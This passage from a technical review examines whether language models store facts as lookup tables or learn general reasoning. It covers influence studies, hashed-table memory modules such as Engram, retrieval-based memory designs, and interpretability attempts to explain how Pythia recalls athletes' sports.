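Reasoning in words is much harder to trace neuron by neuron, so the evidence about it is less direct. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) estimated how much individual training documents influenced two models' answers. Answers to different factual questions depended mostly on different documents, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. For mathematical reasoning, the same documents tended to influence answers to many questions of the same type. These documents often demonstrated a method, in formulas or code, and usually did not contain the answer.

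This is good evidence that the models learned methods from examples. It is weaker evidence of how broad the methods are, because the shared influence was among questions of the same type. A separate narrow rule for each type would produce the same pattern.

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared models' outputs with counts of phrases in the training text. They looked for pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer, and estimated

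P(answer phrase | question phrase) = C(both) / C(question phrase)

where C counts appearances in the training documents. If a question phrase appears 1,000 times and the answer phrase shares a document with it 600 times, the estimate is 0.6. The researchers then measured how well these estimates matched the ranking of the probabilities that Pythia models gave to the same phrases. A high correlation means that the model's output follows the statistics of its training text.

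The correlation was strongest for trivia questions. It was weaker on MMLU, which mixes knowledge with reasoning, and not significant for translation. As the models grew, their performance improved on every task, but the correlation rose only for trivia. Larger models therefore seem to get better at trivia by storing more, and at the other tasks mainly in some other way.

The result for reasoning is the weakest part of the study. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the school maths problems, so Wang and colleagues instead looked at how closely the models' written steps resembled correct solutions. Those steps usually led to a wrong answer, so they are weak evidence about models that can reason well. A low correlation also rules out only one kind of memorisation, because any rule, broad or narrow, lowers the correlation if it covers phrases that were never paired in the training text.

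### A direction for reasoning and recall

If models reason and recall facts in different ways, the difference might be visible in the residual stream. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference in four families of models. They computed the average residual stream at the end of questions that need reasoning and at the end of questions that need recall, then took the difference between the two averages. The resulting direction separated the two groups of questions across several subjects and languages.

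The separation was gradual. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question in a general test needed, and in Llama 3 8B these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the questions' positions along the direction. Programming problems, which need both abilities, fell near the middle. Hong and colleagues report that pushing the residual stream towards the reasoning end improved the models' reasoning. They suggest that the direction switches a model between two modes.

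*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested the idea on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, with 400 questions of similar length. A single direction sorted 99.75% of them correctly, as many as a classifier that used all 1,024 dimensions. But a classifier that used only the words in the questions sorted 96% correctly. Maths problems and trivia questions use different words, so the direction might encode a question's subject rather than the method the model uses to answer it.

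Nabi also examined a version of the model that had gone through reinforcement learning on school maths. A single direction still separated the two groups perfectly, but it had rotated about 63° on average from the original. Unrelated directions in 1,024 dimensions are nearly 90° apart, so the new direction still partly matched the old one. This rotation is a problem for training methods that assume the direction stays fixed.

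The steering result is harder to explain by vocabulary, because changing the direction changed how well the models reasoned. But a model could classify a question as mathematics, switch to a different mode, and still answer it with thousands of narrow rules. The direction is also a pattern in the model's activity, so it doesn't show which weights do the reasoning or how many there are.

### Proofs that nobody had written

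Models now produce results that appear in no training text. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026).

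Claude can't have retrieved this proof, because nobody had written it. So whole answers need not come from storage, even for the hardest questions, but the individual steps still could. Suppose a model has stored 1,000 narrow tricks, each suited to one kind of step. Ten of them can be arranged in 10^30 ways, so almost any ten-step argument the model produces will be new, even if every step is stored. The tricks need not be reliable either, if a program such as Lean can reject the steps that fail.

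No computer could try 10^30 combinations of tricks, so something still has to choose among them. Alpöge made some of the choices himself. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), he guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end. Claude's own choices could come from a general strategy for finding proofs or from many additional narrow rules about which trick suits which situation. Researchers could investigate this as they did with addition, by checking whether the same features guide the choices in unrelated areas of mathematics.

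## Models built with a separate memory

Engineers can build a boundary between storage and computation into a model and see which side the facts end up on, instead of searching for a boundary in a trained model. The designs range from adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model, which is the mildest change, to keeping facts in a database outside the weights, which is the most drastic.

### Extra experts as storage

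Adding experts to a model doesn't add computation if the number that run on each token stays the same. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) tested what the extra weights are good for. They trained models with 8 to 64 experts per layer, two of which ran on each token, and compared them with dense models, which use every weight on every token.

One task was to memorise a phone book of made-up five-letter names and eight-digit numbers. The size of the largest book a model could learn, with at least 90% of the numbers right, depended on its total number of parameters, however few were active at a time. The other task was to find the shortest path between two points in an unfamiliar network of 50 points. Accuracy depended mainly on the number of active parameters, and adding more experts barely helped.

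A proof for one-layer models suggests why. To tell whether two points share a neighbour, the model has to combine both points' connections in one vector, which is all the experts receive. If that vector is too narrow to hold the information, no number of experts can recover what is missing.

Models trained on 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics showed the same pattern. Scores on factual questions rose with total parameters, but on common sense and mathematics the mixture-of-experts models did worse than dense models of the same total size. When Jelassi and colleagues compared models that predicted text equally well, the two kinds scored about the same on reasoning, and the mixture-of-experts models scored higher on factual questions. So extra experts don't seem to damage reasoning, but they improve it less than they improve recall.

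Li's probes of much larger models support the finding about storage, since total parameters predicted factual knowledge better than active ones. The finding about reasoning needs a qualification, because a model can also get more computation by reusing the same weights. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes Logos, a 10.2-billion-parameter model that runs its whole stack of layers twice on every token, with about 1.2 billion parameters active in each pass. Logos ranked second of 30 models in mathematics, behind the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, but was weak at factual recall. These results are what one would expect if reasoning depended more on the amount of computation than on the number of weights, but the comparison isn't controlled, because Vollmer gave Logos a lot of mathematical training text.

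### Engram's hashed table

If many experts mostly store information, storage that takes less computation might replace some of them. Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University tried this with a literal lookup table called Engram, which they attached to two of a model's layers. Engram works in four steps at each position in the text.

1. The model merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitals or a leading space, so "Apple" and " apple" count as the same token.
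2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, and applies eight different hash functions to each sequence. A hash function is a fixed formula that turns any sequence into a row number.
3. It reads one row from each of the 16 resulting tables and joins the rows into a single vector, e.
4. It computes a gate, α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d), and adds αW_V e to the residual stream.

Here h is the residual stream, d is its dimension, W_K and W_V are trained matrices, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the row doesn't fit the context, the gate is close to 0 and the row has almost no effect.

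The hash functions are necessary because no table could have a row for every sequence. DeepSeek has since released a model with Engram, and each of its tables has about 16 million rows, according to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to compress these tables, reports that the model's vocabulary has 99,092 tokens after merging. That allows about 10^15 three-token sequences, or some 60 million per row, though most of them never occur in any text. Two sequences that share a row in one table will rarely share one in the other seven.

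Chen and colleagues also show that the gate depends on context. The model always looks up the same rows for the phrase "a good". But in the deeper of the two modules, the gate's energy (the sum of its squares over the model's parallel residual streams) was 57 times as high in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

Unlike an MLP layer, Engram finds its rows from the tokens alone, and changing one word leads to unrelated rows. This makes it a lookup table in the strict sense, but it uses only the last few tokens. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the last three tokens are "Princess of Wales", so the table can supply the title, but the rest of the model still has to determine which princess it is.

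### Trading experts for table rows

Cheng and colleagues then asked how much of a model should be table. They fixed the total parameters and the parameters active on each token, at a ratio of about ten to one, and varied the split of the inactive parameters between experts and table rows. Loss was lowest with 20 to 25% of the inactive parameters in the table, which is about a fifth of the whole model. In models with 9.9 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109. With about 60% in the table, the model did roughly as well as one with no table, and beyond that it did worse.

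They also trained two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts per layer to choose from. The other had 55 and used the parameters saved for a table of 5.7 billion parameters.

| Test | Experts only | With Engram | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
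| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |

Scores improved least on the two tests closest to pure recall. This is surprising for a model with a separate memory, but it fits the measurements of capacity. Both models have the same number of parameters, so they should be able to hold about the same number of facts. Capacity therefore doesn't explain the larger gains in reasoning.

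Cheng and colleagues suggest that the table does work that would otherwise occupy the early layers, which leaves more layers for everything else. In a smaller model, a single table worked best at layer 2 and helped less the deeper they put it, as one would expect if it replaces early processing. They also compared the residual streams of the two large models and found that layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled about layer 12 of the other. However, they made that comparison at the last token of people's and places' names, where a table of short phrases should help most, so it doesn't show that the model has seven spare layers when it works on a maths problem. Attention may benefit too. In one test of finding several items in a long text, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 97.0%, and the team suggests that this is because attention heads no longer have to process neighbouring words.

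### Switching the table off

To see what the table contributes, the team set its output to zero in the finished model. Scores on factual tests fell to between 29% and 44% of their original level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81% to 93% of theirs. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect when they zeroed the tables in the released model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its PopQA score fell from 52.4 to 15.6, though its wrong answers were still well formed.

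Cheng and colleagues call the table the main store of the model's factual knowledge. But they warn that the model never trained without the table, so switching it off adds noise to the results, especially on tests that mix several abilities. They therefore put most weight on the two extremes, recall and reading comprehension.

On TriviaQA, the Engram model scores 50.7 with its table on and about 15, or 29% of that, with it off. The model trained without a table scores 48.8, so a transformer can evidently store these facts in its experts. The drop shows only that the Engram model came to depend on its table, and leaves open what the table supplies. If the table helps the model recognise a person's name, and later layers hold the facts about that person, then turning off the table would make those facts unreachable without deleting them.

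Evidence from rare names makes it more likely that the table holds at least some specific knowledge. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". Across 4,000 such questions, rows that Chen and colleagues had counted more than 1,000 times in a sample of text accounted for 32% of the two-token lookups in the earlier module, but only 3.8% of their estimated effect on the model. Compressing the tables to one bit per number lowered scores by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 points on the most popular. However, these results would fit either a table that stores the author or one that only helps the model identify the book, because a rare name needs its own row in both cases.

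### An unused table and other designs

Logos was also trained with a 1.77-billion-parameter table of this type but barely used it. After pretraining, the average gate value at each point where the table fed into the model was between 0.0001 and 0.0031. Deleting the table changed the loss by less than 0.001, so Vollmer released the model without it.

Vollmer gives two possible reasons. One is that the layers before the table already combined each token with its three predecessors, so the table had little to add. The other is that with about 1.7 million rows per table, common and rare phrases shared rows, which made the results noisy. The second can't be the whole explanation, because Cheng's team got a clear benefit from a slightly smaller table of 1.6 billion parameters, although they trained on far less text. Vollmer's gate also had an adjustable bias that could close it for every input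 at once, and because of a software error, his models trained with a different optimiser from the one he had chosen. He ran no experiment to separate these possible causes. The result still shows that a model with a table won't necessarily store anything in it.

Whether a table helps also depends on how the model finds its rows. *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) found little benefit when the row depended on the current token alone. *Lngram* (2026), which looks up patterns in the model's internal vectors, got most of its benefit from sequences of two or three. Yet *L3* (Tseng and De Sa, 2026) uses single tokens and still beats mixture-of-experts models with the same computation and total size. In L3, each token has up to 512 rows, and the model uses the residual stream, which carries context, to choose among them.

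### Memory fetched by topic

Apple's design selects memory for a whole question at a time. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 clusters by topic, split each into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until they had 65,536. Each cluster can have its own block of extra MLP neurons. Given a question, a separate program finds the best-matching cluster at each level and attaches those clusters' blocks to a small "anchor" model, which is always in use.

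With a 160-million-parameter anchor, the model fetched 256 neurons per layer from the broadest cluster, 64 from the next and 16 from the third, or 336 in total. The whole bank held 86,016 neurons per layer (16 clusters of 256, 256 clusters of 64 and 4,096 clusters of 16), so the model fetched one neuron in 256, or 18 million parameters out of 4.6 billion. Its average score on tests of specific knowledge rose from 34.1% to 40.3%, close to the 40.9% of an ordinary model with 410 million parameters.

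The gain was greatest for rare facts. An ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the correct atomic number for only 17% of the elements that its training text mentioned least often. With fetched memory about a tenth of its own size, it got 83% right.

Part of any such gain could come from the extra parameters and training, so the Apple team also trained a generic memory of the same size that was the same for every question. On tests of specific knowledge, the 1.4-billion-parameter anchor scored 54.9% with the memory matched to the question and 51.3% with the generic one. On tests of common knowledge, such as reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to, it scored 64.5% and 64.4%. The contents of the bank therefore helped with specific facts but hardly at all with general skills.

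Memory can also be added without changing the anchor's weights. Training only the memories, with the 160-million-parameter anchor frozen, raised the score on specific knowledge to 39.2% and slightly improved the score on common knowledge. This is evidence against the strongest version of the shared-weights view, which holds that a model can't learn many new facts without changing the weights it reasons with. When the researchers added memories to the frozen open models Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, common knowledge scores fell by one or two points, perhaps because those models' original training data was better than Apple's. These results don't show where the frozen models stored the facts they already knew.

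Pouransari and colleagues also looked for the best way to split a fixed running size of 410 million parameters between the anchor and its fetched memory. They tried anchors of 260 to 410 million parameters and filled the remainder from a memory bank of 6.3 billion. A split of about ten to one, with roughly 370 million for the anchor and 40 million for the memory, predicted Wikipedia text best. They warn that this ratio may not hold for other sizes, other amounts of training, or anchors trained together with their memories.

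### Facts in an external database

The designs above still keep facts in trained parameters. Yoav Artzi's group at Cornell moves the facts out of the model and into a database. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), the group trained models to look facts up, arguing that lookup is much easier to learn than the facts themselves. Each fact had to be written as a subject, a relation and an object, and the model had to write out each query in words. In *Updates* (2026), Artzi called that version brittle.

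Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, describe its successor. Gemini 3.1 Pro first marked the facts in a small set of documents and wrote a question for each, and smaller models learned from these examples to mark the rest. During training, the language model's loss leaves the marked words out:

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_<t), summed over every token t that is not part of a marked fact

The model therefore gets no reward for predicting "1889" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and learns to produce a marker there instead. A second loss trains the vector at the marker to match the vector of a question with the same answer. When the model generates text and produces a marker, the software finds the stored vector closest to the one at the marker and inserts the words stored with it. The main database has about 240 million entries, all from Wikipedia.

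The table compares three versions of a 360-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia.

| Test | Ordinary training | With database | Database switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |

On SimpleQA Verified, a version trained on more web text scored 21.7, about level with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test is meant to measure what a model stores in its parameters, so the comparison mainly shows how much a good database helps a tiny model.

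T-REx is the most informative of the four tests of whether the weights no longer store the facts, because it is the only one on which the ordinary model did well. Without its database, the new model scored 27.4, compared with 46.3 for an ordinary one, so it had learned much less, though still something. The marking may have missed some facts, and the model could get others right from narrow rules, such as the usual language of people from a given country. Blocking the markers also puts the model in a situation it never trained for, as with Engram.

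The model with the database did about as well as the ordinary model on general language understanding, so learning fewer facts did no visible harm. This is encouraging for Karpathy's idea of a cognitive core but doesn't yet test it, because models of this size can't do much reasoning with or without a database. The model also didn't always use the database well. Most of its errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry, and forcing it to look something up before answering raised scores by up to 9.3 points.

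### What a best ratio measures

None of the ratios in these studies gives the share of an ordinary model that is lookup table. Even in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has separate tables, the share depends heavily on what is measured. The model has 196 billion parameters in its Engram tables and another 552 billion elsewhere, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running it, so the tables are 26% of its parameters. They are 40% of its stored bytes, because they use more bits per parameter than most of the rest. For each token, the model reads only 12,288 of the table parameters, while at least 8 billion other parameters are active. Without the tables, it loses 70% of its score on PopQA.

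The designs also differ widely among themselves.

| Model | Memory's share of stored parameters | What happened without the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Logos | 15% | Loss unchanged |
| Engram, 26.7 billion parameters | 21% | Kept 29% of its TriviaQA score |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 26% | Kept 30% of its PopQA score |
| Apple, 410-million anchor | 97% | Atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20% with the best-matching sixteenth of the bank blocked |

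Apple's best split of ten to one counts only the parameters in use at one time, which can make its memory look smaller than Engram's. Counting the whole memory bank, that model was about 94% memory.

*Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) advises putting no more than half of all parameters into a table of short phrases. That limit is where the table stops being better than more experts, not where it helps most. Engram's break-even point is close to this limit when measured the same way, since 60% of its inactive parameters is 54% of its total.

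Even in agreed units, a best ratio shows only where the next parameter would reduce the loss most. At Engram's optimum, moving a few parameters between experts and table makes no difference to the loss. Where that optimum falls depends on how efficiently each does its job. If an ordinary model used half its weights to recognise common phrases, and a table could do the same work with a fifth as many, the best table might take up only a tenth of the model. The best share could also be small because the table is inefficient, with every variant of a phrase needing its own row. So even if the best share is one fifth, an ordinary model could use far more or far less than a fifth of its parameters for lookup.

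The training text must also matter. A larger table should help more with text full of obscure names than with algebra, but Cheng's team varied the amount of computation and not the kind of text. The table also holds more than facts about the world, since the gates open on set phrases such as "by the way", and the remaining experts presumably still store facts.

The break-even point may be more informative than the optimum. More than half of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters could go into a table indexed by only two or three tokens at a time, and the model would still predict text as well as before. The experts replaced by the table may nonetheless have been doing more than lookup. Each additional expert helps less than the last, so removing some may do little harm, and an average over all text can hide worse predictions on the few tokens that need hard reasoning.

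## Whether a stored lookup can be explained

Researchers have explained in a few lines how a small network does modular addition, but a table of facts may have no such short explanation. The most thorough attempt to find one is *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from December 2023 by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team tried to work out how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, looks up which sport an athlete plays, and largely failed. They then argued that a pure lookup has no full explanation except the list of its entries.

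### Five layers and 1,500 athletes

The team used prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They reduced the lookup to a small subnetwork by ablating the parts of the model it didn't need. For a two-token name, the first two attention layers add a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. MLP layers 2 to 6, which have about 50,000 neurons in total, process the sum, and a linear classifier can then extract the sport from the result. The subnetwork was right 86% of the time on a filtered set of names.

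These layers have to recognise combinations of names. If they only added up separate evidence from each first name and surname, giving Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan high scores for basketball would also give "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan" a high score. The team tested two ideas about how the layers recognise these combinations.

The simpler idea, which the team calls single-step detokenization, is that individual neurons detect whole names. One neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so each neuron would serve several. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan might be active when the first name is Michael or Tim and the surname is Jordan or Duncan. It would also respond to "Tim Jordan", but each athlete would activate many neurons, so these errors would mostly cancel out.

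Under the other idea, hash and lookup, the early layers scramble each name into a code unrelated to the codes for similar names, much as Engram's hash functions turn similar phrases into unrelated row numbers. Later layers then match the code to a sport.

| Idea | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step | The five layers work independently of one another | Cutting the connections between them damaged recall |
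| Single-step | The same neurons supply every fact about an athlete | For nine facts about Michael Jordan, mostly different neurons mattered |
| Single-step | The neurons that supply the sport combine the two names themselves | They did only about 23% of the combining |
| Hash and lookup | A classifier can't find the sport in the early layers, then suddenly can | Accuracy started at 50% (chance is 33%) and rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step at layer 5 |
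| Hash and lookup | The early layers treat known and unknown names alike | Known names produced larger outputs |
| Hash and lookup | The early layers make "Michael Duncan" unrelated to Michael Jordan | Most layers went 60–70% of the way, compared with 20–40% for layers with shuffled weights |

The 23% comes from a measure of how much a neuron responds to a full name beyond the sum of its responses to the first and last names. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on Michael Jordan and averages 2 on other Michaels, 2 on other Jordans and 1 on everyone else. Its score is 5 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 2. A neuron that only added up evidence from the two names would activate at 3 on Michael Jordan and score 0. In the median case, the neurons that pass the sport directly to later layers accounted for 23% of the total effect. Earlier neurons accounted for the rest, which is inconsistent with the single-step idea.

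Both ideas therefore failed in their strict form. The results fit a looser version of the second idea, in which the early layers mostly scramble names but also pick up some information about the sport. The team found this version extremely hard to refute.

One neuron in layer 5 did have a fairly clear meaning. It was more active on a baseball player than on an athlete from another sport in 89% of random pairs. Fixing it at its average activation raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron was partly strengthening signs of baseball that earlier layers had already produced, and in Wikipedia articles it also responded to unrelated text, such as "External" in "External links".

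The team gave up after six or seven person-months. The lookup it was trying to explain was very small compared with the layers it searched. Storing which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays takes at most 1,500 × log₂ 3, or about 2,400 bits. The five layers have about 260 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, they could hold about 500 million bits, so nearly everything in them must serve other purposes.

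### Microfeatures and macrofeatures

To explain the failure, Google DeepMind distinguished two kinds of feature. A microfeature, such as "is Michael Jordan", describes one input or a small cluster of very similar inputs in highly specific terms. A macrofeature, such as "first name is George", describes many inputs in general terms and can support a general rule if it is relevant to the task.

1. A pure memorisation task has no relevant macrofeatures, because a relevant one would make earlier examples useful for new ones.
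2. A circuit explanation breaks a computation into simple steps, each with an intermediate result that means something in terms of the task.
3. The intermediate results of a pure lookup can only be irrelevant macrofeatures or arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures, such as a weighted sum over individual athletes.
4. The only circuit explanation left is a trivial one, which writes out every input with its output.

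The athletes provide examples of both kinds of feature. "First name is George" is present through all five layers, but it doesn't determine anyone's sport. "Plays baseball" is relevant, but the model has it only after the lookup has succeeded, so it is the answer rather than an intermediate step.

The failed experiments fit this argument but give it limited support, because the team would also have found no meaningful steps if it had tested the wrong ideas. In a cleaner test, the team trained small networks only to memorise random labels for pairs of integers. The data had no hidden regularities, yet the team found these networks no easier to interpret. It left the details out of the posts because the results were all negative.

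### How well a name predicts a sport

The first step of the argument assumes a pure memorisation task, and predicting an athlete's sport from their name is not quite one. A classifier that saw only the summed vectors for the two names, before any of the five layers had processed them, reached the 50% accuracy in the table on athletes it had not trained on. Some tokens may occur in only one famous name, and a name's cultural origin may help predict the sport.

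In what Google DeepMind calls "memorisation with rules of thumb", earlier examples help somewhat with new ones, but a perfect score still requires memorising. English plurals are one example. Another is a set of coloured points in which blue ones are nearly always circles and red ones nearly always crosses. If nine points in ten follow that pattern, and the two colours are equally common, storing a point's colour and shape together takes about 1.47 bits instead of 2. Tasks like these have relevant macrofeatures, so researchers may find meaningful intermediate steps for the part that follows the rule, but the exceptions are still a pure lookup.

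The rules of thumb remove less than half of the information in the athletes' table. If the three sports are equally common, each entry takes log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Suppose every name makes one sport 50% likely and the other two 25% each. An entry then takes 1.5 bits, a saving of only 5%. The saving would be greatest if every name ruled out one sport and left the other two equally likely, which also gives 50% accuracy. An entry would then take 1 bit, a saving of 37%. A more powerful classifier might get more from the names, but on these figures at least 63% of the information has to be memorised. The first step therefore holds for most of the information in the task, but not for the task as a whole.

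### Facts that form a map

The way a model stores facts may also reflect how they relate to each other. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) describes models that memorise individual links between entities but arrange the entities' vectors according to the whole pattern of links. The vectors therefore also capture relationships between entities that never appeared together in training.

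For example, suppose a model learns only which stations on a railway line are next to each other. With a plain table of pairs, getting from the first station to the tenth takes nine lookups. If the stations' vectors lie in order along a line, the model can compare the first and tenth directly. A station's position on that line is a macrofeature, even though each fact the model memorised concerned a single pair. Noroozizadeh and colleagues report that this kind of storage turned a hard task of chaining many links into an easy task with one step. The models learned such a geometry even when it was more complex than a plain table, so saving space can't be the whole reason they learned it.

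This result is evidence against treating every stored fact as an isolated entry. Geography and family trees have plenty of the same kind of structure, so an explanation of how a model stores them could describe the map instead of listing the links. The argument about pure lookups still applies to facts with no such pattern, such as birthdays, which lack the order that stations have.

### Explaining the storage without the entries

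A different objection applies to the second step, which accepts only explanations whose intermediate results mean something in terms of the task, such as sports or names. A lookup can have another kind of explanation. Engram's designers can describe exactly how it picks a row, reads it and sets how much of it to use, although a row number means nothing in itself and the description doesn't cover what any row contains.

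Google DeepMind accepts that a trained network's storage might also be organised in a way that can be described. Each neuron might be a weak classifier, only slightly better than chance, with the network adding up their outputs. If 1,001 neurons each favoured the right one of two sports 55% of the time, independently of one another, the majority would be right 99.9% of the time. No neuron would need to stand for anything in particular. The team worries that there are countless ideas like this and no efficient way to search them. Each time an experiment refutes one, a slightly different version remains. The team also suggests asking why a model gives an answer instead of how, by tracing the answer back to particular training examples.

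Some researchers have since tried to write the weights of a memorising network themselves, reasoning that anyone who understands how facts are stored should be able to store some without training.

*Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, a blog post from April 2025, gives a small example of a network that uses two neurons to store a table of nine bits. The network takes two tokens, each with three possible values, and outputs the bit for that pair.

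| First token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum (the stored table) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 3 | 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 |

The three digits in each cell are for the three values of the second token. Neuron 1 is active when each token is 1 or 3, and neuron 2 is active when the first is 1 or 2 and the second is 2. Each neuron covers a simple block of cases, but the blocks add up to a table with no simple pattern. The trained networks seemed to do something similar with messier numbers, including neurons that subtract. They stored about 2 bits per parameter, while the best hand-made scheme stored 1.58, so the post concludes that it can't fully explain the trained networks.

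### A challenge to write the weights by hand

In 2026, a public challenge set the same problem on a larger scale. Entrants must store random facts, each linking a pair of input tokens to a label, in a network with one layer of ReLU neurons and fewer neurons than input tokens. They may calculate the weights by any method except gradient descent or another general-purpose optimiser, because the method is supposed to serve as an explanation of how the network stores the facts.

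The organisers' own solution assigns each label a set of neurons, and these sets overlap. For each fact, the input weights keep all of the correct label's neurons inactive and make as many other neurons as possible active. Each active neuron lowers the score of every label it is assigned to. The correct label therefore scores zero, and a wrong label scores below zero if any of its neurons is active.

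Suppose one neuron belongs to the label "red", and the red facts are the pairs A–P, A–Q and B–R. The neuron gives A a weight of −1, gives B and R weights of 0, and gives all other tokens +1. It then adds the weights of the two tokens it receives:

- A–P and A–Q give −1 + 1 = 0, and B–R gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the neuron is inactive on every red fact.
- C–P gives 1 + 1 = 2, so the neuron is active and rules out red.
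- A–R gives −1 + 0 = −1, so the neuron is inactive even if A–R has some other label.

Another of red's neurons has to catch the last case. The more facts the network stores, the more often none of them does.

When a network had to get only 90% of its facts right, networks with hand-written weights held about 9.7 times fewer facts than trained networks of the same size, and capacity grew with size at nearly the same rate in both. When every fact had to be right, the hand-written networks fell further behind as they grew. Keeping the hand-written input weights and training only the output weights cut the shortfall to a factor of about 3.5. Training the output weights is an ordinary linear classification problem, so much of what remains unexplained is how training sets the input weights.

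One of the organisers later reported that AI agents working on the challenge had found hand-coded solutions that seemed to match trained networks, and sometimes slightly beat them. The organiser wanted to check these solutions before publishing them. If the checks confirm them, they close the gap in capacity, but they don't show that trained networks use the same method.

In an easier version of the problem, the layer has one more neuron than there are input tokens, and a person can write weights that store every possible pair without error. The first token switches on its own neuron, and the second sets that neuron's activation to a number that stands for the label. The extra neuron is always on and helps convert the number into the label. This scheme is easy to understand, but it uses only two active neurons for each fact, and the organisers think training is unlikely to find it. Their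 main solution is also unlike trained networks, because it identifies facts by which neurons are inactive, while trained networks seem to use the active ones. The organisers' agents are now looking for solutions with weights and activations that resemble those of trained networks.

### Random features and swappable memories

A group at Stanford has a simpler recipe. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, presented an early version, which the challenge's organisers began to adapt. In preliminary tests it did better than their own solution but still fell well short of training. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, then reduced the recipe to one formula:

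MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx), with B = Σᵢ vᵢ(Akᵢ ⊙ Gkᵢ)ᵀ

A and G are matrices of random numbers, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The vectors kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of fact i. The output matrix B is a sum of outer products, as in the associative memories that Bietti and colleagues studied, but with the random products in place of the original keys. This roughly squares the overlap between two keys. If all the keys have length 1, a key's overlap with itself stays at 1, while an overlap of 0.1 with the wrong key shrinks to 0.01, so wrong entries interfere much less.

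For keys and values that point in random directions, the number of weights this needs grows with the number of facts at the slowest rate that information theory allows. But even the best variant, which calculates A and G from the facts instead of drawing them at random, needs about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained MLP, or up to 3 times as many inside a one-layer transformer. These factors aren't directly comparable with those from the challenge, because its inputs are pairs of tokens, and facts that share a token have similar inputs.

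Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP is equivalent to a memory of this general type, after an adjustment for correlations between its neurons' activations. Like the key-value formula, the theorem also applies to layers that run algorithms, so it can't show which layers act as memories.

In a practical test, the researchers trained a one-layer transformer on invented facts about books and their authors, with all the facts stored in a separate, frozen MLP. To change 10% of the facts, they replaced the MLP with one that stored the revised list. The swap scored 0.999 on a measure that combines changing the right facts, leaving the others alone and handling reworded questions. The best existing editing method scored 0.550. Perplexity on the rest of the text rose by only 2%. But the facts were in a separate MLP from the start, so the result doesn't show that anyone could extract the facts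 from Llama.

### Entries, scheme and meaning

Explaining a lookup could mean any of three things. The first is listing its entries, such as which sport each athlete plays. The second is describing how the weights turn a name into an answer. The third is interpreting the output, so that a researcher can tell that the vector the lookup produces stands for "plays baseball".

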